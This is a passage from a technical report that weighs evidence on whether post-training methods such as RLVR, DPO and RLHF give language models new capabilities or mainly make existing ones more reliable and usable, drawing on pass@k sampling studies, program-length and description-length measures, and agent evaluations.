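| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 hardly changed. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4.

The trained models solved almost no problems that their starting models hadn't solved. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model hadn't solved. That starting model had already gone through instruction training, so the programming comparison isolates the effect of RLVR but doesn't show what the original base model could do.

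Yue and colleagues also tested a model trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. The trained model beat its base model at every value of $k$, which shows that the method can detect when training expands what a model can solve.

Their own results don't support their broader claim that base models consistently score higher at large $k$. When they compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, three of the trained models scored slightly above the base model's 69.1% on the Omni-MATH test at $k=256$, and all six scored above the base model on MATH-500. These differences are too small to show an expansion, but they don't show a contraction either. The clearest losses came with longer training.

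### Lucky guesses and longer training

A correct final answer doesn't prove that the reasoning behind it was sound. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would get a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Qu also warns that sampling many times produces accidental successes when there are few possible answers.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. They call this measure CoT-Pass@K, where "CoT" stands for "chain of thought". An 8B model checked each chain of thought several times. (This is a different team from the one that studied how RLHF misleads raters.)

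They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with RLVR. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which was released after the base model's training data cutoff. The benefit was less apparent on two easier tests, MATH-500 and AMC23, and there was no benefit on Minerva.

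Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions themselves to check whether the models had reached correct answers by luck. On the hardest GSM8K problems that the models could solve at all, the base model produced at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. On the hardest AIME problems, the base model did so for five of six and the trained model for four of six. They also point out that a program is unlikely to pass every test by luck, and the programming results followed the same pattern as the mathematics results.

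Lucky guesses therefore probably explain some, but not all, of the base models' performance on AIME. The hand checks cover few problems, and the automated check relies on a judge that makes mistakes, which also accumulate with $k$. If a model reaches the right answer 20 times by faulty reasoning, and the judge wrongly accepts 5% of faulty chains, the judge has a 64% chance of accepting at least one of them. Wen and colleagues reduced this risk by also reporting results that required every check of a chain to agree. A judge could also wrongly reject sound but untidy reasoning from the base model, which would exaggerate the benefit of training.

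Another reply is that most experiments stop too early. According to Wen and colleagues, *ProRL*, a 2025 paper on prolonged reinforcement learning, found new reasoning patterns after training. It suggested that earlier work may have covered too few subjects and stopped before real exploration could begin, but it also acknowledged a loss in pass@k. In the Omni-MATH experiment above, longer training lowered pass@256, though that run used only 2,000 problems from one subject.

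### Follow-up work in 2026

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks individual problems during training. The model began to solve some problems it had failed in all 256 attempts, but as training continued, it stopped solving a growing number of others. The total number of problems it can solve may therefore fall even while it learns to solve new ones. When training used only problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on both benchmarks. Training on problems the model already solved more often could lower pass@256.

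This is good evidence that pass@256 doesn't have to fall, but weaker evidence of new ability. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time, so a problem that looks unsolvable before training may be one the model already solves, but rarely. Some problems would also switch between solved and unsolved if the analyst sampled the same model twice.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that the effect of training on pass@k, the share of problems a model solves in at least one of $k$ samples, varies with the training data, the test and the base model. Training a Qwen3 model on mathematics increased pass@k on the BoxNet benchmark but reduced it on AIME 2024. Adding programming data reversed the direction of the change on a programming test. The paper shows mathematically that reweighting existing strategies can produce either an increase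 or a decrease. The outcome depends mainly on whether training raises or lowers the success rate on problems where that rate is near $1/k$.

Researchers still disagree about whether RLVR can do more than this. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that ordinary RLVR can only exploit, preserve or collapse what the base model already contains, and that going beyond it requires something else, such as search or a stronger model's answers. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a planned sequence of problems can take a model beyond its base.

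*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) discusses the same decline in pass@k after SFT on written-out reasoning, so the loss isn't specific to reinforcement learning. If a finished chat model does worse than its base model at large $k$, an analyst can't assume that preference optimization is the cause.

Part of the disagreement is about what to count. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes measuring the share of problems that a model solves at or above a set reliability. In the two-problem example at the start of this section, with a 50% threshold, the model scores zero out of two before training and one out of two afterwards, even though its pass@100 falls. Reporting several thresholds shows both the gain in reliability and the loss of rare successes.

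### What is known about RLHF and DPO

These RLVR results don't carry over directly to preference optimization, which rewards answers that people like whether or not they are correct. Yue and colleagues did the runs behind the Omni-MATH table without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the reweighting formula doesn't describe those runs.

Few studies test preference optimization directly. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) measures pass@k for standard DPO and for a variant that lets developers control how varied the model's answers are. The variant did better on GSM8K, but the two methods scored almost the same at large $k$ on HumanEval, a programming test. The form of the DPO objective can therefore affect pass@k, but this comparison doesn't establish whether DPO raises or lowers pass@k relative to the starting model.

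The Olmo 3 result mentioned earlier comes closest to a direct answer. DPO raised the share of AIME problems solved within 32 attempts, which suggests a real gain in capability. But in the RLVR experiments, base models sometimes needed hundreds of attempts to match the RLVR-trained models, so 32 may be too few to tell whether the model could already solve those problems before DPO.

A proper test would compare an SFT checkpoint with its preference-optimized successor, such as those of Olmo 3, on mathematics and programming problems. It would sample at least 1,000 answers per problem from each model at that model's best temperature. For open-ended prompts, it would also use best-of-n sampling with the same reward model.

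### Evidence that the range of answers narrows

Repeated sampling solves more problems only if a model's answers to the same problem differ. Suppose two models each get 30% of answers right on average. One solves 30% of the problems every time and the rest never, so its pass@100 is still 30%. The other has a 30% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, so its pass@100 is nearly 100%. If preference optimization makes a model's answers more alike, it could lower pass@k even while average accuracy improves.

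Kirk and colleagues measured this by sampling 16 summaries of each of 500 Reddit posts. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike than the SFT model's, both in wording and in meaning as a language model represents it. A third measure, how often the summaries contradicted each other, was about the same for both models. Summaries of *different* posts also became slightly more alike, which suggests the RLHF model was settling into one style. Best-of-16 did not have this effect on wording or meaning, so the reward model alone can't explain it.

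The evidence is weaker for general instructions, where initial experiments found no meaningful difference in diversity. These diversity measures suit short texts, and RLHF tends to lengthen answers, which makes comparisons harder.

When Kirk and colleagues increased the penalty for moving away from the starting model, performance fell and the summaries of each post became even more alike. Yue and colleagues saw a similar effect when they added a small penalty to RLVR. Pass@1 was about the same, but pass@128 was much lower.

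*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) tests models on tasks where being predictable is a disadvantage. It compares successive stages of training using Llama 3.1 and its Tülu 3 versions. Each model played rock paper scissors and a hiding game against a program that had access to the model's probabilities and countered its most likely move. The scores are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

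| Model | Rock paper scissors, 8B | Rock paper scissors, 70B | Hiding game, 8B | Hiding game, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| SFT and DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| SFT, DPO and RLVR | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |

DPO lowered all four scores. In the hiding game, SFT lowered the models' scores by 45 to 52 points, and DPO lowered them by another 32 to 36. In rock paper scissors, DPO lowered scores more than SFT did.

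When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the post-trained models also answered 7 far more often than expected by chance. When asked for ten such numbers in a row, they most often produced a sequence with no repeats, which would happen about once in 650 tries if the numbers were random. The base models repeated numbers about as often as expected by chance.

West and Potts then held four small poetry contests between a 70B base model and two post-trained versions. People judged the base model's poem the most original in all four contests, but liked it best in only one. Their preferences correlated more strongly with how pleasant a poem was than with how original it was, so training on preferences would probably favour pleasant poems.

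These are losses for people who use the models in the ordinary way, but they may not be losses of capability. West and Potts used one plain prompt for each task, and a better prompt might restore some of the unpredictability. A model that can run code could also call a random number generator. Less variety doesn't always mean fewer correct answers either, because a model could phrase every solution to a maths problem in the same way and still try several methods.

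### What repeated sampling can't settle

Pass@k works for mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers. Most of the writing that preference optimization is meant to improve, such as advice, summaries and stories, can't be checked this way. A reward model can score it instead, but has the biases towards length, style and confidence described earlier. If best-of-n matches RLHF on these scores, it may only mean that both methods produce responses that the same reward model scores highly.

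Even with a perfect checker, pass@k measures what a model can produce rather than what a user can get from it. Yue and colleagues say they use it to find the limits of a model's reasoning, not to judge its practical value. The difference is large when good answers are rare. Suppose a user of the model that gives a good answer 1% of the time can recognize 90% of good answers but also mistakes 5% of bad ones for good. From 100 samples, the user will accept on average about five bad answers and one good one, so an accepted answer picked at random will be good only about 15% of the time.

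In the earlier example, the trained model gives that answer on 60% of first attempts because it does much of the selecting that the user could not do.

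## Measuring how much information the gain requires

Repeated sampling shows how often the earlier model already succeeds. Another approach is to measure how much information a developer has to add before the model succeeds reliably. A one-line note can tell a French speaker to translate a letter, but it is too short to teach someone French. If a few examples or a few kilobytes of instructions are enough to produce an ability, they are probably too small to contain the ability, and the base model must have held most of it already.

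### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities during pre-training, and that later training mostly teaches it which format to use with people. If that is right, a small set of good examples should be enough for this later training.

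"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned a 65B LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens in total, with no preference optimization. Three quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and the researchers wrote most of the rest in the style of a helpful assistant. Crowdworkers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with others on 300 prompts.

| Opponent | LIMA's answer equal or better |
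|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43% |
| Claude | 46% |
| Google's Bard | 58% |
| DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF | 65% |

These percentages include ties, and raters still preferred GPT-4's answer 57% of the time.

LIMA also did better than the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples from another dataset. In a separate test with a 7B model, training on up to 16 times as many examples didn't improve ChatGPT's ratings of the answers, whereas filtering the examples for quality raised the ratings by half a point on a six-point scale. Adding 30 conversations to LIMA's 1,000 examples raised the share of excellent replies in live chats from 45% to 76%.

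The experiment shows that a model can get good ratings without RLHF. It doesn't measure what RLHF adds, because LIMA and DaVinci003 have different base models. It also relies on ratings of responses to mostly everyday requests, which can miss large gaps in ability. The number of examples is a crude measure of information, since an example may be a line or a page long and may contain only what the model would have written anyway.

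### The shortest program that reaches a score

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, count bits instead of examples. They define the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

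$T$ is the task, $\delta$ is the target score and $\theta$ is the model's weights. $P_\theta$ is a program that can use those weights, but its length excludes them and so counts only what someone has to add to the model. According to the hypothesis, many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one once a pre-trained model is available.

No algorithm can compute this minimum in general, but any program that reaches the score gives an upper bound on it. If a 5,000-bit program works, the shortest one is at most 5,000 bits. A short program therefore suggests that the model lacked little, but a long one is weak evidence that it lacked much, because a shorter one may exist that nobody has found.

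Vergara-Browne and colleagues build programs in three ways:

- A data program contains training examples. When it runs, it fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the test questions.
- An adapter program contains a small set of extra weights, usually at 16 bits each, and attaches them to the model.
- A prompt program contains worked examples or instructions, as URIAL does, and leaves the weights alone.

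The model itself compresses the text in the data and prompt programs. A token that the model gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 1 bit at 50% and about 10 bits at 0.1%. Predictable text therefore adds almost nothing to the length, which comes mostly from tokens the model gives low probability. The Python script counts towards the length, but standard software libraries don't.

The choice of method can change the bound by a factor of about 100. Other researchers had compressed the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights to about one bit per parameter, which would be about 3 billion bits for SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters. But the full set of maths training examples takes only about 30 million bits, and a program can use it to repeat the fine-tuning.

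With an empty prompt, the pre-trained versions of SmolLM3, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K, a school maths test. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. Most programs this short are prompts, and their script takes 3,704 bits. If this one is a prompt too, its compressed text takes about 650 bits, the same as about 80 characters of plain text.

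Olmo 3 32B reached 78.4% with a program of about 1.2 million bits (150 kilobytes), so the last 6 points required a program about 275 times longer. The information required also varied by task. A 3,992-bit program raised Olmo 3 7B's English-to-French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. On IFEval, the models needed slightly more than 10 million bits (1.25 megabytes) to reach their best scores.

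Much of the jump to 72.2% probably comes from fixing base models' trouble with bare questions. That fits the hypothesis, but it also makes the size of the jump a poor measure of how much reasoning the program added.

### How post-training changes the length

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared pre-trained and post-trained versions of SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 7B. Post-training raised SmolLM3's best GSM8K score from 58.4% to 82.8% and its best IFEval score from 49.6% to 70.5%. It also shortened the program needed. The pre-trained SmolLM3's GSM8K score did not level off until the program reached about 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes), enough to replace every weight in the model. The pre-trained Olmo 3 7B's score levelled off at about 5 million bits (625 kilobytes). After post-training, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits had little effect on either model.

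The shorter program doesn't show that post-training only brought out existing abilities. A program's length doesn't include the weights it uses, so anything that post-training put into the weights no longer counts towards that length, whether or not it was new. The program would also have become shorter if post-training had taught the model an entirely new subject.

The length needed with the *pre-trained* model is more informative. Olmo 3 7B reached its best pre-trained score of 67.6% with 625 kilobytes, a tiny amount compared with the roughly 24 terabytes of text used to pre-train it.

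SmolLM3's higher best score is harder to explain as a usability gain, because the pre-trained model scored only 58.4% even with a program that could replace all its weights. But the post-training data for both models included training material for GSM8K and IFEval. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this could partly explain the shorter programs, and they ran two other tasks as a check. Most of their experiments also use pre-trained checkpoints from the end of the first training stage. SmolLM3 then trained on another 3.2 trillion tokens before post-training, so if this comparison used the same checkpoint, some of the gain may come from that extra training.

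These figures also cover post-training as a whole, but someone could use Olmo 3's SFT and DPO checkpoints to repeat the comparison for preference optimization alone.

### Separating eliciting from teaching

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much useful information a model absorbs as it trains. Before each update, they record how many bits the current model would need to encode the next correct answer. They add up these costs over the first pass through the data, then subtract what the same number of new answers would cost under the final model:

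$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1};\, x_i, y_i) \;-\; n\,L_{\mathrm{test}}(\theta^*)$$

EDL stands for excess description length. The term $\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i)$ is the loss on answer $y_i$ to question $x_i$ after the model has trained on $i-1$ examples, and $L_{\mathrm{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the final model's average loss on new questions.

The subtraction removes whatever the model can't learn in a way that generalizes. For example, if the answers are coin flips, encoding one hundred of them takes 100 bits during training, and encoding another hundred with the final model would also take 100 bits, so the EDL is zero.

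An example combining two of Donoway and colleagues' toy models shows how the measure could separate eliciting an ability from teaching one. In the eliciting case, a model can already answer a type of question in eight ways and gives each the same probability. The first training example requires 3 bits and shows which way is right, so later examples require none. In the teaching case, the model has to learn a code of 1,000 symbols, each with one of eight arbitrary meanings. Each symbol requires 3 bits the first time it appears, because knowing one symbol doesn't help with the others.

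| Training examples | Eliciting: EDL per example | Teaching: EDL per example |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03 bits | 0.14 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.003 bits | 0.79 bits |
| 2,000 | 0.0015 bits | 0.89 bits |
| 10,000 | 0.0003 bits | 0.30 bits |

In the eliciting case, the total stays at 3 bits, so the average falls from the start. In the teaching case, the average first rises. After 100 examples, most symbols in the test are still new to the model, so what it has learned rarely helps. The average falls again once the model knows most of the code and further examples mainly repeat what it has learned.

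Donoway and colleagues report the same two patterns in experiments on Llama and Qwen models. When they first taught a model a skill such as multiplication, a later task that used the skill switched from the teaching pattern to the eliciting one and needed 10 to 100 times less information. This is the best support for the method, because the researchers knew which models already had the skill. *Bits That Count*, which uses the same measure, reports that a few bits in a single example can often unlock much of a model's best performance when the model already has the ability.

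The method has practical limits. The first examples often teach a model the answer format, which makes the average fall early even when the task is new. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer. The result also depends on training settings such as the learning rate. The most important limit for this report is that the theory covers only SFT. Donoway and colleagues say that preference optimization and reinforcement learning need further work.

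An earlier paper from the same group, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, counts trained parameters instead of bits. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters can hold at most 1,600 bits.

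Needing to train only a few parameters doesn't prove that an ability was latent, because some behaviours may be easy for any model to learn. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a control for this. Researchers train a random fraction of a model's parameters and divide the resulting score by the score from training all of them. They repeat this with models of similar size that they believe lack the behaviour. If those models learn it just as easily, the small number of parameters shows only that the behaviour is simple.

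Comparing models of different sizes can serve the same purpose. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that fine-tuning on 29 examples of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning recovered substantial reasoning performance in the 32B version of Qwen2.5-Instruct, but produced small gains or losses in the 1.5B and 7B versions. The 29 examples can't have contained the whole ability, or the smaller models would have gained more from them.

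### Gains that need more than a few examples

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the hypothesis on tasks with known answers. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on increasing numbers of examples, and scores kept rising along a power law:

$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

$P$ is the score in per cent, $D$ is the number of examples, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and task. For Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, $a$ is 19.47 and $b$ is 7.66, which gives about 36% after 100 examples and 59% after 5,000. Doubling the score takes $2^{7.66}$, or about 200, times as many examples. On coding, the same model's fitted score rises only from 33% to 39% over that range.

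Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the wrong answers. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 training examples, while reasoning errors continued to fall. The hypothesis therefore seems to hold for format but not for everything the model learned.

They also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and compared it with a copy fine-tuned on 1,000 GSM8K examples. The LIMA-tuned model scored 14.7% on GSM8K and the GSM8K-tuned model scored 46.5%, but a GPT-4o judge preferred the LIMA-tuned model's answers to the same problems 84.4% of the time and the other model's only 0.24% of the time. This seriously weakens the evidence in *LIMA*, which came from similar comparisons, but it weakens the hypothesis itself less, because 1,000 maths examples are still very little data.

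Raghavendra and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B on news from after its training data ended. With the relevant news item in the prompt, the base model correctly answered 49% of direct questions and 34% of questions that required a further step. A version fine-tuned on older multi-step questions got 86% and 71%. They conclude that post-training helps a model use new knowledge. But the base model missed about half the direct questions even with the answer in its prompt, so it may well have had trouble with the format, and part of the gain could be usability. They used no worked examples in any of these tests and left RLHF to future work.

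In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the superficial part of post-training directly. They trained Llama 2 base models to imitate Llama 2's chat version, which has been through SFT and RLHF. They changed only the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into probabilities for the next token.

| Model | GSM8K, 7B | GSM8K, 13B | TruthfulQA, 7B | TruthfulQA, 13B |
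|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.7% | 6.6% | 34% | 23% |
| Base with new output layer | 14.0% | 22.6% | 66% | 55% |
| Chat | 23.0% | 32.4% | 68% | 71% |

The new output layer recovered all of the improvement on tests of safety and toxic language, 78% of it on TruthfulQA and 58% on GSM8K. One example suggests what was missing. Asked for the total cost of some pastries, the modified model correctly worked out the three amounts, $204, $160 and $330, but added them up to $894. The chat model gave the correct total of $694. Chen and colleagues conclude that post-training also improves reasoning and the use of context.

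Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that there is no good reason to equate "superficial" with the output layer. When they trained only that layer of Olmo 3 7B, they got neither short programs nor high scores. The layer is also large. In Llama 2 7B it has about 131 million parameters, or 262 megabytes at 16 bits each, whereas a few kilobytes raised Olmo 3's maths scores. A much smaller change elsewhere in the model might therefore reproduce a gain that changing the output layer doesn't.

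Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply to Raghavendra and colleagues that a model can reach a high score with little information and still need much more to reach its limit. Olmo 3 32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a 150-kilobyte program, and their longest programs did not improve on that substantially. This reply makes the two sets of results compatible, but it also makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to say how short the program must be or how high the score. A testable version has to specify both, such as 70% on GSM8K with a program under one kilobyte, which Olmo 3 32B achieved.

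### Short programs can be costly to find

The length of a program doesn't measure how much work it takes to find it. Specifying one of 1,024 candidate prompts takes only 10 bits, but someone may have to test all 1,024 to learn which is best. A user who doesn't know the right prompt can't use the ability, even if the prompt is short.

Finding the program may depend on a model that has already had the training under study. IFEval has no training set, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues generated one with the fully post-trained Olmo 3 32B Think and kept the answers that passed an automatic check. Their programs for the pre-trained models on IFEval used this data, but the programs' lengths don't include the data or compute used to train Olmo 3 32B Think.

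The measure also ignores how much time the program takes to run. A short program could contain just the rules of chess and instructions for a model to learn by playing against itself. After enough games, the model might play better than any person, but most of that skill would come from the computation, and little from the program or the original model. To rule this out, an analyst would need to know the program length required without a pre-trained model, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues say is difficult to estimate.

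The same reasoning applies to RLHF. InstructGPT's raters ranked up to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. Nine answers can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a ranking without ties contains at most 18.5 bits. All the rankings together contain at most about 610,000 bits, or 76 kilobytes, so they can't have supplied much of what the finished model could do. But reinforcement learning then used the reward model to score 256,000 new answers, and a model could in principle develop a new skill through that much trial and error.

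For DPO, the labels may be only a small part of the information. The labels on Olmo 3's 200,000 preference pairs contain at most one bit each, or 25 kilobytes in total. But the preferred answers came from Qwen3 32B, and the model could learn things from their text that it could not learn from the labels alone. A fair count would therefore include the bits that the SFT model needs to encode the answers.

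## Deciding whether a figure shows usability or capability

Suppose a developer reports that preference optimization raised a score by 10 points. To find out what kind of gain this is, an analyst can give the earlier model more and more help and see how much of the gap remains:

1. Give the earlier model a well-made prompt and good sampling settings.
2. Sample it many times, up to a budget fixed in advance, and check whether any of the answers are good enough.
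3. Compare the two models on tasks with checkable answers, in case the original score came from raters.

| Result | What it implies |
|---|---|
| A good prompt closes the gap | A usability gain, because users no longer need the prompt |
| The gap survives prompting, but repeated sampling closes it | Greater reliability. This is a usability gain if users could realistically take and check that many samples, and a capability gain if they couldn't |
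| The later model leads at every budget tested | A capability gain, at least up to the largest budget |
| The later model leads with one attempt but falls behind with many | Greater reliability, at the cost of some rare successes |
| Raters prefer the later model, but its accuracy hasn't changed | Better style or clarity, or errors that raters miss. It is no evidence that the model can solve harder problems |

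In practice, a gain often falls under more than one of these rows. *PostTrainBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that try to automate post-training, reports that base models averaged 7.5% on bare questions and 18.1% with worked examples in the prompt. Instruction-tuned models averaged 51.1%. The examples therefore closed 10.6 points of a 43.6-point gap, or about a quarter. The other 33 points could still be mostly improved reliability, and only repeated sampling would show whether they are.

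### When the earlier model never succeeds

Repeated sampling is hardest to interpret when it finds no successes. Qu studied this with a toy task that has two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit. Each problem requires a sequence of two to four operations, including both kinds. Qu gave small models different amounts of supervised practice, then trained them all with the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded only fully correct solutions. The table shows the results for Qwen3-1.7B on 150 new problems.

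| Practice before reinforcement learning | Pass@1, before and after | Pass@64, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| One operation only | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Both operations, separately | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Both, plus 100 combined examples | 6%, 45% | 18%, 48% |
| Both, plus 300 combined examples | 75%, 99% | 89%, 100% |

In the last row, most of the gain is in pass@1, as Qu expects when training amplifies solutions the model already finds. With 100 combined examples, pass@64 also rose by 30 points, so training enabled the model to find solutions it had usually missed in 64 attempts.

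The top two rows have identical scores, although one model lacks a skill and the other has both skills but can't combine them. An analyst can tell these cases apart by testing each skill separately. Qu also suggests giving the model the first few steps of a correct solution and measuring how often it finishes. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time alone and 60% of the time when given the first two steps, it can do most of the solution but has trouble starting it.

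Both checks can mislead. Some models scored close to zero when Qu asked for the second operation by itself, yet used it correctly inside complete solutions. Gemma-3-1B, after practising both operations separately, solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each, but Qu found that it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once before reinforcement learning. That training therefore had a few successes to reward, and it raised the model's pass@1 to 48%. Judged by the test problems alone, the gain would look like a new capability.

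The models were small, the task was artificial, and the reward was all or nothing. Preference optimization can learn from comparing two wrong answers, so it might make progress where this training could not. An analyst who finds no successes before preference optimization should therefore report the number of attempts and sample answers to the training prompts as well as the test prompts.

### Three views of what counts as a capability

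Lambert thinks post-training mostly elicits what the model learned in pre-training. *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, from his newsletter Interconnects, compares the base model to a Formula 1 car's chassis and engine. Teams start the year with these and spend the season improving the aerodynamics and other systems. The best teams gain more during a season than from one chassis to the next.

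Lambert's main evidence is how little data reinforcement learning needs. Researchers once tried to teach models mathematics with up to 14.3 million worked examples, whereas reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems now gets much better results. He infers that the useful behaviours were already latent in the model. He doesn't think this makes post-training superficial, because a base model that learns to reason at length on some maths problems also improves on many other reasoning tests. He also accepts that post-training can teach new skills, but says it is hard to tell when a skill is entirely new.

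A small problem set isn't strong evidence that training only revealed an existing skill, because the model may attempt each problem many times. If a developer samples 16 answers to each of 5,000 problems and goes through the set ten times, the model learns from 800,000 graded attempts, which could be enough practice to develop a new skill.

Another view is that reliable access is itself a capability, because an ability is useless if nobody can call on it. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* takes a version of this position by requiring a minimum success rate. The case is clearest for long tasks, where reliability compounds, as in the earlier 200-step example. With $n$ independent steps that each succeed with probability $p$, the chance of finishing is $p^n$. Raising $p$ from 90% to 98% lifts success on a 20-step task from about 12% to 67%.

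| Steps in the task | Success at 90% per step | Success at 98% per step | Attempts the 90% model needs to match one by the 98% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 90% | 3 |
| 20 | 12% | 67% | 9 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 36% | 88 |
| 100 | 0.003% | 13% | about 5,400 |

The last column holds only if someone can recognize a successful attempt and failed attempts do no harm. Neither condition is safe to assume for an agent that sends emails or deletes files, so there may be no substitute for the gain in reliability in such an agent.

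The calculation also assumes that one mistake ruins the task. If a user can check each step and ask for one retry, the 90% model gets 99% of steps right and finishes a 20-step task 82% of the time, more often than the 98% model does alone. Even without a user, a 90% model that corrects half its own mistakes gets 95% of steps right and finishes 36% of the time. Whether greater reliability adds a capability therefore depends partly on whether the user or the model can catch mistakes during the task.

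The third view, held by Li and Liu and by Qu, is that the line between usability and capability depends on the budget for prompting and sampling, as accessible support does. An obvious objection is that an analyst could get either verdict by choosing a convenient budget.

Tying the budget to real costs would help. Suppose a specialist charges $50 for a task, and each attempt by the model costs 50 cents to run and check. The model could make up to 100 attempts before it cost more than the specialist. In the table, the improvement on 20-step and 50-step tasks would count as usability, since the earlier model could match it with 9 and 88 attempts. The improvement on 100-step tasks would count as capability. If sampling became cheaper, the budget would allow more attempts, so the same training could count as a capability gain one year and a usability gain a few years later. This seems to me the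 most useful of the three views, provided the analyst publishes the budget and the scores for attempt counts above and below it.

### Evidence from agents

In 2024, the research organization METR measured the effect of post-training on agents. An agent is a model run inside a program, called a scaffold, that lets it take actions such as running commands. METR put successive versions of GPT-4 into the same simple scaffold and gave them 195 tasks from 12 families. The tasks included building a web server, repairing a faulty one, solving programming puzzles and estimating unfamiliar quantities. Question answering and reasoning made up about 61% of the total weight.

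The base model succeeded on 5 ± 2% of the tasks, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30 ± 6%. METR reports the gain as 26 percentage points. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the 95% interval is about 20 to 32 points. The gain was similar to that from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's most elaborate agent. METR's own work on prompts, tools and a reward model for choosing actions added another 8 points, which was not statistically significant.

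This was the effect of all OpenAI's post-training, so it doesn't show how much came from preference optimization. It may also be too large, because METR showed the base model an example of an agent at work but spent only a day or two trying to improve its performance. METR also left out some families of tasks when a GPT-4 Turbo agent had no successes in a trial, which may have exaggerated the differences between agents. But METR developed its methods mainly on GPT-4, so it may have overestimated the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4, which would make post-training look less important by comparison.

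The rise from 5% to 30% doesn't show whether the model became more reliable at tasks it could already sometimes solve. If the base model had a 5% chance on every task, it would have matched the finished model's 30% success rate when given seven attempts per task. If it always solved the same 5% of tasks and never the others, more attempts wouldn't have helped. On 20-step tasks where every step must succeed, raising the success rate per step from 86% to 94% is enough to raise the overall rate from 5% to 30%.

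*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) provides the repeated sampling that METR's study lacks. It gives base models a simple scaffold and compares them with their post-trained versions on agent tasks. The base models scored lower with few attempts, but on most of the benchmarks they overtook the post-trained models by 128 attempts. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, base models reached a pass@128 of over 85%. Larger Gemma 4 base models generally needed fewer attempts to catch up.

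These results suggest that much of what post-training adds to agents is reliability. They matter most to someone who needs one good solution and can test many candidates. A real shopping agent can't test candidates this way, because that would mean placing 128 orders and keeping only the right one.

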